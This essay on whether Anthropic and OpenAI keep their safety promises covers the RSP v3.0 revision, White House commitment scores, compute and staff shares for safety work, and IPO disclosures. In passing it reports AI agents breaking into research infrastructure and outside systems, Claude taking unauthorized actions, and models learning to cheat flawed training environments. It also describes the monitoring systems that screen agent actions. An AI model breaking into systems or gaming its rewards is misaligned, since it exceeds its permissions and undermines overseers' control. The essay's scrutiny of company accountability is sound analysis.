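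Anthropic acted on one of its conditional pledges in May 2025, when it put ASL-3 safeguards in place, including classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that in such cases it had been unsure whether its models had passed the threshold and had applied the safeguards as a precaution. It also wrote that the policy had led it to develop stronger protections than it otherwise would have. Only Anthropic can judge that claim, but the safeguards exist, and at least one of them blocks harmless questions, which annoys some paying customers.

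Anthropic's record on the levels beyond ASL-3 is worse. In a discussion that Mowshowitz reprints, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the company had committed to working out the conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. Nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

### The February 2026 revision

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the promise to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model. Anthropic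 would adopt stronger measures if rivals did, or if it had a clear lead.

The threshold for automated AI research also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic no longer promises to make that case, though it recommends that the industry do something similar. The change came four months before Favaro and Clark's report on how much of its own development Anthropic had delegated to Claude.

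In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. The Risk Report assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company went ahead with them. The Roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and the executive responsible for the policy, gave the reasons in an interview for Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. The company had hoped its promises would lead to legislation or a treaty, but neither had come. He argued that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it would lose the ability to study the most capable models and to warn about them credibly. Anthropic added that some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company,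 citing a report by the research institute RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

The prisoner's dilemma is a serious reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic made the promise, because the race with OpenAI and Google was already under way in 2023. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer piece, also objected to Anthropic's repeated statement that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, because he thought "will not" was more accurate.

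The defence that Anthropic broke no promise, because its pledge had always been conditional and it had always been free to revise the policy, covers only part of the change. Williams and Freund give this defence some weight, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But the old exception applied when a rival had crossed a threshold first or was about to, in which case weaker safeguards at Anthropic would add little to the risk. Mowshowitz points out that under the new version, Anthropic could be the first to cross.

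Critics also complain that Anthropic let people believe its policy was binding. Hubinger had told one sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz argues that people chose jobs and allies based on that belief, and that Anthropic benefited. Hubinger replied that he had only said what the conditions were, not that they would never change. That is a fair reading of some of his words, but the conditions give outsiders little protection if the company can change them whenever it is close to meeting them.

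Even the harsher critics thought it was better for Anthropic to drop the promise openly than to break it quietly later. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held accountable for having made it.

### Did the strict promise make Anthropic understate risk?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave another reason for dropping the pledge. According to Transformer, he said the old commitments had created pressure to understate the models' abilities in internal risk assessments and had done little to improve safety.

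Anthropic's conclusions could drift in the convenient direction without anyone lying, because the company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. It may have to spend heavily on security or stop training if it finds that the model has, but it can carry on if it finds that the model has fallen just short. The evidence is often ambiguous enough to support either finding, since current models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge and slower studies tend to finish only after a stronger model is out.

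Karnofsky was arguing for his own revision, but his admission is more believable because it is an awkward one for a company to make about its risk assessments. The one threshold decision described above went the other way, since Anthropic was unsure in 2025 and chose the stricter safeguards. This was probably because Anthropic called the burden of ASL-3 reasonable, whereas the next levels could have meant a pause, which would have created much more pressure.

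If the pressure was real, Anthropic could have relieved it by removing the penalty for finding a high risk or by letting someone else assess the risk. It mostly chose the first. Anthropic must get independent review of a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted the report, though it said it was already piloting outside review. Its stated reason is that no well-established organisations exist to do such reviews. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with reviewers would help to create some.

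Removing the penalty makes it easier to be candid, but it also means that Anthropic could release a model even if its Risk Report described an unacceptable danger. Williams and Freund expect such a report to attract far less attention than a pause would have. A little of the old pressure to find the danger acceptable in itself may also remain, because Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report if it justifies a release partly by arguing that the model adds little to the danger from rivals' models.

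Williams and Freund mildly favoured the revision because they preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not have followed. They also suggested that Anthropic could have committed, without waiting for anyone else, to a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for the goals in its roadmap. Outsiders could have tracked that commitment from year to year, but Version 3.0 contains no such minimum.

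The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026, bringing the total since 2023 to nine. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, but anyone who relies on a promise in the policy needs to check which version it comes from.

### The promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, share information about risks and support safety research.

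*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

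The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The averages hide large differences between one promise and another:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
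| Report uses its models are unsuited to | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the listed kinds of risk | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best where a promise required little more than publishing something useful to customers or joining a group. All 16 got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, but Wang and colleagues could not establish that its members shared information about risks there. Labelling AI-made images and sound had the highest average score of the eight commitments, at 92.2%, but half of the companies had nothing to label because they made no models that generate images or sound. The other half averaged 83.9%.

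Companies scored lowest on protecting models from theft. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it reports. The second-lowest average, 34.4%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies may disclose little about security partly because a detailed description of their defences would help thieves, but that doesn't explain the low score for rewards, which only work if people know about them.

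The indicator most relevant to resources is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and publish evidence that it gave the team adequate resources, authority or both. Google and Inflection passed, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two highest total scores, did not.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without publishing proof got a zero, even though the companies had never promised to publish proof of anything except their public reporting. It is just as serious that a company can neglect a promise and still score well. OpenAI came first in a study covering the year it closed its Superalignment team. The score was based on the company's own documents, so refusing a team's requests for chips didn't lower it. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether companies had changed their behaviour or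 had merely promised what they were already doing. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to settle that point.

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies made another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The main one was to publish a safety framework, a policy of the same general kind as Anthropic's. By Williams and Freund's count, 11 other companies have adopted one since Anthropic published the first. That is a real change in what the industry publishes, but the count doesn't reflect what the frameworks contain. Anthropic's framework from before February 2026 included a promise to pause, but its current one does not.

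### Which promises to believe

The ASL-3 safeguards are the best example of a company keeping a safety promise at some sacrifice to itself. Anthropic had described them in advance, it could build them without anyone's help, and a delay would have held up its own models. Its pledge to pause also had a trigger, but Anthropic itself judged when the trigger had been met, and pausing might have made it fall behind its competitors. It withdrew the pledge before it had to pause. OpenAI's 20% pledge shows that a number alone isn't enough, because without a published baseline, a schedule and a definition of safety work, the company could reinterpret the pledge later.

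Precise wording may help companies keep their promises, but companies may also be precise mainly about things they already expect to manage. The ASL-3 safeguards, for example, were both better defined and less demanding than those for higher levels. There are too few cases to separate the two effects. Either way, precise pledges let outsiders find out sooner when a company falls short.

Judging by this record, the companies will probably keep their 2026 promises to publish reports and take part in joint bodies. A promise to admit outside evaluators is worth more if it names the evaluators, sets a date and lets them publish their findings. Promises to slow down if rivals do the same have the weakness that ended Anthropic's pause pledge, unless someone outside the companies enforces them. Amodei's promise to "redouble" safety work includes neither a figure nor a date.

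Anthropic's roadmap does include deadlines. In a second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists a roadmap for policymakers due by July 1, 2026. Amodei's policy essay came out in June, shortly before that deadline. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to have world-class internal teams attacking its own safeguards and fully automated investigation of attacks. Anthropic will grade itself on both goals, and "world-class" is open to interpretation, but outsiders can at least ask in January 2027 whether the automated system exists.

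## How much computing power goes to safety work?

Outsiders could not tell what the 20% in OpenAI's 2023 pledge was a share of. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave percentages that also need interpreting. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute during one week in July. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had moved 5 to 10% of compute from training new models to safety.

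Chen's claim is closer to what an outsider wants to know because it describes a reallocation. But it is not known what total the percentage refers to, how much compute safety work had before, or how long the change will last. Anthropic's figure has a clear total and a date, but it predates the incidents and appeals that might have changed the company's priorities.

### Anthropic's week in July

The 6% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, five days after Amodei's essay on pacing. Anthropic wanted the public to be able to follow how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide up their compute, and it gave its own numbers for each. In the week it sampled for compute, July 13 to 20, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety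 work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, evaluation and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) as examples of what Anthropic counts as safety work. Evaluation therefore gets only part of the 6%.

Anthropic called its figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capabilities equally, it counted the compute as capabilities work. This makes 6% something like the lower of two possible counts. If the mixed work took, hypothetically, another 10% of research compute, counting it as safety would raise safety's share to 16%. The rule also covers only work that is evenly split. Somebody still has to decide whether other jobs lean towards safety or capabilities, and a company could raise its reported share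 next year by judging a few large jobs differently.

The safeguard classifiers that screen questions and answers run mostly while Anthropic is serving customers, so most of the computing power they use presumably falls outside research compute. Developing and testing them does count as research. A company could therefore use a lot of computing power to protect the public from misuse of its models without much effect on a percentage like this one.

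One week can't show a trend, and it may not be typical, because research compute includes a few very large jobs. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute in a week, including 6 for safety work and 40 for a large training run. If the run ends and its chips sit idle the next week, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 6% to 10% (6 of 60), even though safety work still uses 6 units.

Anthropic's compute was also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that the company's spending on compute would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. If research took the same part of the total in both quarters, safety's share could have halved while spending on safety stayed flat, or stayed the same while that spending doubled. Without an earlier figure, outsiders can't tell which is closer to what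 happened.

The biggest limitation is that the sample ended on July 20, the day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face and eight days before the employees' statement. In September, Amodei promised to "redouble" Anthropic's safety efforts. The 6% can't be evidence that Anthropic kept that promise, but it would be a useful baseline for checking it. If the promise covers compute and "redouble" has its usual meaning of a large increase, a later measurement with the same rules should be well above 6%.

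According to Soni, Anthropic will publish its new measures regularly. On October 25, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* was still reporting on the July week. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators and plans to let them monitor metrics like these. That would be an improvement, since the 6% so far rests on the company's own records and its own sorting of them. Anthropic added that it would expect its numbers to shift if there were coordination on pacing. That may be true, but Anthropic could also raise safety's share without waiting for its rivals.

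### The other figure, 12%

Anthropic also gave a figure of about 12%, which several readers misunderstood. It is safety's share of the compute used for research that Claude itself carried out. For research as a whole, safety's share was about 6%.

EconoTimes instead took the 12% as the size of AI-driven research, implying that AI systems accounted for about an eighth of Anthropic's research compute. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. That is closer, but it describes a share of research compute as a share of all compute. "Safety monitoring" also suggests only watching agents, but the safety work includes research on how to build safer models.

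The two percentages imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of all research compute, allowing for rounding. If it had used more than half, the 12% of its compute that went to safety would alone have exceeded 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, then out of every 100 units of research compute, Claude would have used 25, with 3 for safety, and people would have used 75, also with 3 for safety. Safety's share of the research led by people would then have been only 4%.

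People probably still choose and supervise the biggest training runs, which use enormous amounts of compute and are mostly capabilities work. Leaving those runs out would raise safety's share of the remaining compute, even if Claude and the staff had the same priorities. Safety projects may also be smaller on average and easier to hand to an agent. Either factor could give Claude's work a higher safety share without Anthropic directing its AI researchers toward safety more than its human ones.

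The 12% will matter more if Claude takes over more of the work. Soni reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work (not compute) in August, up from 1% in March, on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. If safety kept its 12% of AI-driven research while such research grew, its overall share would rise even if Anthropic made no decision to favour it. That share could just as easily fall if Anthropic started letting agents run the big training jobs.

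According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed using such numbers to reserve some compute for safety work and to limit how much AI research agents can use. Either would be a stronger commitment than publishing the percentage, because Anthropic would be deciding in advance who gets the chips when there aren't enough.

### What OpenAI moved

In August, before Chen's interview, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that it was "a good time to slow down" and that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute". Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, reprints the remarks. Chen's figure of 5 to 10% may describe the same shift. His statement is better than Altman's because OpenAI's employees could contradict a range.

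OpenAI almost certainly moved compute internally that summer. On July 20, the company shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later published a chart of what happened next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the chart and concludes that the compute "moved rather than stopped".

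This is to be expected, since chips cost nearly as much idle as busy and any company that suspends one kind of job will look for another. The important question is how the freed compute was split between safety and other capabilities work. The same article reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI in August was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Researchers there clearly still had chips to use, though the experiments could have been about anything.

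Some of the compute went to monitoring. In August OpenAI described a system that monitors its models during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for success. The system covers all such training, and all evaluations, in which the model can use tools and is at least as capable as a model called Sol. After OpenAI decided on August 7 that its newer model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

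This monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and OpenAI says it won't charge customers for it. The figure is unrelated to the 20% in the 2023 pledge. It also doesn't mean that a fifth of OpenAI's research compute goes to safety, because plenty of research falls outside the monitored category. Even within that category, monitoring would use 20 units of compute for every 100 units of ordinary work, which is a sixth of the total.

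If OpenAI counts this monitoring as safety work, it could account for all of the shift Chen described. Monitoring that adds 20% to the compute an activity uses would take 5% of the company's compute if the activity takes 25%, and 10% if it takes 50%. Reinforcement learning and testing could plausibly make up that much of research. But Chen may have meant only alignment research, not monitoring.

It matters which he meant. Monitoring is real safety work, and by OpenAI's account it used a notable amount of computing power. But OpenAI had just discovered its own agents attacking its own systems, and most companies would want to stop that even if they weren't worried about AI's long-term risks. The amount of monitoring also rises and falls with the amount of training being monitored, so it is partly a routine part of capabilities work. A study of why models develop bad aims would be better evidence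 of a change in priorities, since OpenAI could have gone on training without it.

### A level and a change

The two companies' percentages can't be compared to see which one is doing more. Anthropic's is the share that went to safety work in a given week, while Chen's is the size of an increase.

If Chen meant 5% of research compute, safety work at OpenAI could have gone from 1% to 6%, the same share as at Anthropic in July, or from 10% to 15%. Anthropic might have risen to 6% after years at 2%, or fallen to it from 12%. OpenAI could have made the bigger change and still give safety work a much smaller share than Anthropic does, or a much larger one.

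The percentage also depends on whether the total is all compute or only research compute. If research uses half of a company's compute, 5% of all compute is 10% of research compute. Under the same assumption, Anthropic's 6% of research compute would be 3% of all its compute.

Chen's words could be read still more narrowly, with the percentage referring only to the compute used for training new models, which could be a very small part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only 9.6% of that, or about $500 million, went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released.

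To see whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu of Epoch AI looked at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their research compute spending when they sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated how many calculations each company's released models had needed, then priced them at typical chip rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Final training runs were 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The estimates are rough, and three companies are weak evidence about the industry, but all three spent most of their research compute budget on something other than final training runs.

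The table applies these proportions to an imaginary company that uses 100 units of compute, half of it for research and a tenth of that half for final training runs. The last column scales the result to $50 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend that much on compute in 2026. The dollar figures are illustrations based on the assumptions that research takes half of OpenAI's compute and that the 2024 proportion for final runs still holds. Either assumption could be well off.

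| What the 5 to 10% is a share of | Units moved to safety | Share of research compute | Illustration at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 5 to 10 | 10 to 20% | $2.5 to $5 billion |
| Research compute | 2.5 to 5 | 5 to 10% | $1.25 to $2.5 billion |
| Final training runs | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1% | $125 to $250 million |

The highest figure is 40 times the lowest. On the top row, OpenAI would have given safety a larger share of its research compute than all its final training runs took in 2024. That would be a drastic change, but possible while the company's largest training run was on hold. On the bottom row, the change would be hard to notice. The middle row seems the most natural reading for a head of research talking about research, and "training new models" probably includes much more than final runs. Both are guesses about what Chen meant.

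How long the shift lasts matters as much, because these amounts are for a full year. If OpenAI moved the compute back after two months, it would have spent a sixth as much, and the shift would look more like cleanup after a security breach than a change in priorities.

"Compute" can mean money spent, chip time or calculations performed. Denain and Wu measured money, and they note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If safety jobs kept their chips only half as busy as other jobs, 6% of a company's chip time would be about 3% of the calculations it performed. A company can choose whichever measure looks best, so its figures from different dates are comparable only if they use the same measure.

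### How much would a real shift cost?

A similar calculation gives a rough idea of what Anthropic's 6% might be worth. At $6 billion a quarter, the company would spend about $460 million a week on compute. If half of that went to research, safety work would have received about $14 million in the sample week. Again, this is only an illustration, because the share for research is an assumption and the $6 billion is for the previous quarter.

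In almost any other research field, $14 million a week would be a lot, but it is a small part of the budget for a company of this size. The dollar amount matters more for finding methods that anyone could use, while the 6% share matters more for oversight that has to grow with the company.

Moderately raising the share of computing power that goes to safety would set a fast-growing company's capabilities compute back by a few weeks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and finds signs that both OpenAI and Anthropic would keep up a similar rate in 2026. If a company growing that fast moved 5 to 10% of its compute away from capabilities work, it would have as much for that work as before after two to four weeks. It would stay two to four weeks behind where it would otherwise have been for as long as it kept the new division. Doubling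 a 6% safety share to 12% would put it about two and a half weeks behind.

This estimate assumes smooth growth, whereas new data centres come online in large steps, and it treats all compute as equally useful. A delay of two to four weeks is not trivial for companies that watch each other's releases so closely. But it is small compared with the risks that Amodei and Altman have described in public, and a company could accept it without an agreement with anyone. The delay from a pause has no such limit, because a company that stops while the others continue falls further behind every week.

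So a shift of this size is only moderate evidence of sincerity. A company that cared mostly about its reputation might well accept a few weeks' delay in exchange for good press, particularly just after its agents had broken into other people's computers. Keeping the new share for a year would be more convincing, as would a much larger shift.

### Does safety research need many chips?

Compute may be the wrong thing to measure. Much safety research is thinking up good experiments, reading what a model wrote, or arguing about what would count as a dangerous ability, and none of that needs a data centre. The safety project that Anthropic gave to its agents in the spring of 2026 used nine agents and roughly $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The $14 million in the illustration above would pay for more than 700 such projects every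 week. If most safety research is like this, it is short of good problems and people able to judge the answers rather than compute, and a 6% share might be plenty.

Researchers have often said otherwise. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team complained about a shortage of chips, and Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI seems to have refused the team's requests deliberately. Sources told Fortune that the vice president of research informed the team that its requests were being declined, and that others, including the chief technology officer, were involved in the decisions. Neither executive responded to the magazine.

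That was in 2024, and OpenAI has far more compute now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It could easily spare an amount today that would have been generous for the old team. But the models that safety researchers need to study have grown too, and the complaint was about who got priority, which more chips don't necessarily change.

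Both sides can be right, because they have different work in mind. Experiments on small models take little computing power and are a good way to find out whether an idea is promising. Finding out whether it works on the models people are worried about requires testing it on those models, which takes much more. The result of the $18,000 project didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, because it never ends. In August Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time and screened every action before an agent carried it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, out of more than a billion that month. According to Infobae, a second system reviews records afterwards and flags one or two cases in every 1,000.

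Compute is also becoming a substitute for staff. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human effort, according to The Next Web. But high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. When agents do much of the work, the number of chips a team gets partly determines how many researchers it effectively has. A safety team with excellent people and few chips would then fall behind a capabilities team of the same size, even if everything it wanted to study needed little compute.

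A low share of compute doesn't prove that a company neglects safety, especially in research where a clever idea matters more than scale. That caveat applies much less to monitoring and to tests on the largest models. A company could resolve much of the uncertainty by also publishing the fraction of requested compute that its safety teams received. If they received nearly all of it, 6% might be what the work requires. If the company turned down requests, as OpenAI did before mid-2024, its safety researchers could have used more.

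## What do staff numbers, accounts and published research show?

Besides chips, safety work needs people and money, and much of it is published as research. Outsiders can check these somewhat better than they can check chip use, because employees list their jobs on LinkedIn, research papers are public, and Anthropic had to show investors its accounts in October 2026 before it sold shares.

### Anthropic's transfers

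In the second part of his essay on pacing, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models quickly and cheaply). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of people out of the same teams in recent months "for the indefinite future".

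Rojas, Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* all describe the 100 people as additional to the dozens. That puts the total between about 125 and 200. Mathur adds that the larger group includes some of the company's senior technical team leaders.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, according to Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so 2% to 4% of its staff moved. Everyone who moved was technical, but the 5,300 includes salespeople and lawyers. If half of the staff are technical, 5% to 8% of the technical staff moved. The three teams that lost people would have lost a larger share. If they had 1,000 members between them, which is only a guess, they lost at least an eighth.

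Anthropic was also growing fast. It had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), so it added about 3,000 people in nine months, or 11 a day. At that rate, it took about two weeks to add as many people as it had transferred.

Safety's share of the staff depends much more on whom Anthropic hired than on whom it moved. Suppose 15% of the 2,300 employees, or 345 people, worked on safety. Keeping that share at 5,300 employees would take 795 people. If Anthropic had hired nobody for safety and transferred 200 people, it would have 545, and the share would have fallen to about 10%. The real share could be much higher, but nobody outside the company can tell without a count of safety staff from before and after.

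A transfer to safety work still means more than a new hire in one respect, because it takes a person away from capabilities work. Transferred staff also know how the newest models are trained, although those who excel at making training faster may take a while to become useful in alignment research.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how long the 100 transferred staff stay in safety work, and none of the three articles gives a period. Anthropic announced the transfers together with a delay to its next big training run. A pretraining team can spare people more easily while its run is on hold, although they would still have had smaller-scale research to do. If all 100 went back after six weeks, the company would have given safety work about 12 person-years, compared with 100 for every year they stayed. Rojas reports that the dozens who moved earlier have no planned return.

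### The transfers in the spring

Anthropic had moved people on this scale before. In April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

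Anthropic disclosed this on August 31. The transfers had happened months earlier and were mostly over, but the next day Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company "is reallocating resources toward model security", which made them look like a response to the July incidents. Adding the 150 to the autumn transfers gives more than 275 people, but most of the 150 had probably gone back to building products by then.

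| When | How many people | From | To | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | About 150, plus some researchers | Product teams; pretraining and reinforcement learning | Security, reliability and privacy; safeguards | Mostly until early summer |
| Months before November 30 | Dozens | Pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference | Alignment and security | Indefinitely |
| From November 30 | More than 100 | Pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference | Alignment, security, monitoring, safeguards | No end date reported |

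The spring transfers are interesting evidence because Anthropic made them before its chief executive was calling for a slowdown and said little about them for months, so publicity is very unlikely to have been the motive. But Anthropic had strong business reasons for them. By its own account, its new model Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Business customers also pay for reliability and privacy, which have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

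The effort was the largest transfer of staff that Anthropic has put a number on, but it missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", Anthropic wrote. The company's chief executive was soon asking the whole industry to do more of this kind of work. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. The break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in July began in an outside company's test environment.

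Counting transfers misses people who do safety work without changing teams. Also in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. An environment is a practice task with scoring rules, and a badly made one rewards a model for cheating. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and problems were piling up because a person had to judge each one the software flagged. During the freeze, the employees who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It later found that some human reviewers had approved flawed environments after dismissing the software's warnings as false alarms.

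That month may have involved a lot of safety work that a count of people by team would miss. The work would also be hard to classify as either safety or product work, because models that learn to cheat are dangerous and also perform their tasks poorly.

### How many went to evaluation?

The autumn transfers went to four kinds of work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes security as preventing others from stealing, sabotaging or manipulating its models, safeguards as preventing people from using the models dangerously, and alignment as keeping the models from causing harm on their own. All of these involve some evaluation, since a company needs to test whether its safeguards hold and its models behave safely. But Amodei did not list evaluation as a destination, and the reports do not show how the 100 were split among the four.

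A large share of them may have gone to security. Mathur describes highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, software Anthropic is writing to replace other companies' code, and more than 18,000 security problems it has found and fixed. Some of this keeps dangerous models away from people who would misuse them, and some of it protects what Mathur calls the company's algorithmic secrets from competitors.

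If 60 of the 100 people went to security, at most 40 went to work that Anthropic would not have needed anyway to protect its business. The true split could instead be 40 to security and 60 to other work. Either way, 100 is an upper limit on how many people moved to finding out whether the models are safe. It does not measure verification, which requires people who do not work for Anthropic.

### New teams and departures

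In March 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, a unit that studies the risks of AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that the institute combined three existing teams under Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. One was the Frontier Red Team, which studies what AI models can do in cyberattacks and had recently used Claude to look for vulnerabilities in Firefox. The merger may have given these researchers more influence, but it did not in itself add staff.

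Some staff also moved away from safety work. In January Anthropic set up Anthropic Labs to develop experimental products. One of its two leaders is Ben Mann, a co-founder whose earlier work at the company focused on alignment and reducing harm, according to Observer. In February Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes a farewell post in which Sharma said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", at work and elsewhere. This complaint is about pressure in general and does not mention the team being refused chips or staff positions.

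Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the members to other jobs. The small team, formed in 2024, mainly explained and promoted the company's mission, so closing it probably ended little or no safety research. Andrea Vallone's departure the month before may have mattered more. She had led OpenAI's research on how a chatbot should respond to users in emotional distress, and went to work on alignment at Anthropic under Jan Leike (The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*).

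Such news is weak evidence about either company. A well-known researcher who moves from one AI company to another does not change the industry's total effort, and OpenAI may have replaced Vallone with three people or with nobody. Chen, OpenAI's research chief, claimed to have moved 5 to 10% of compute to safety but did not say whether any researchers moved too, so the claim doesn't show whether the safety staff grew.

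### What investors learned

Before selling shares, a company has to publish a prospectus describing its business, accounts and risks. US law makes the company liable to investors for false statements in it, so a safety spending figure in a prospectus would be stronger evidence than one in a blog post.

The draft IPO filing that Reuters saw in September did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. In the draft, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and their returns uncertain, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Articles covering the public version in late October list no safety figure either. The omission is not suspicious in itself, because companies rarely split research spending by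 purpose and the rules don't require them to.

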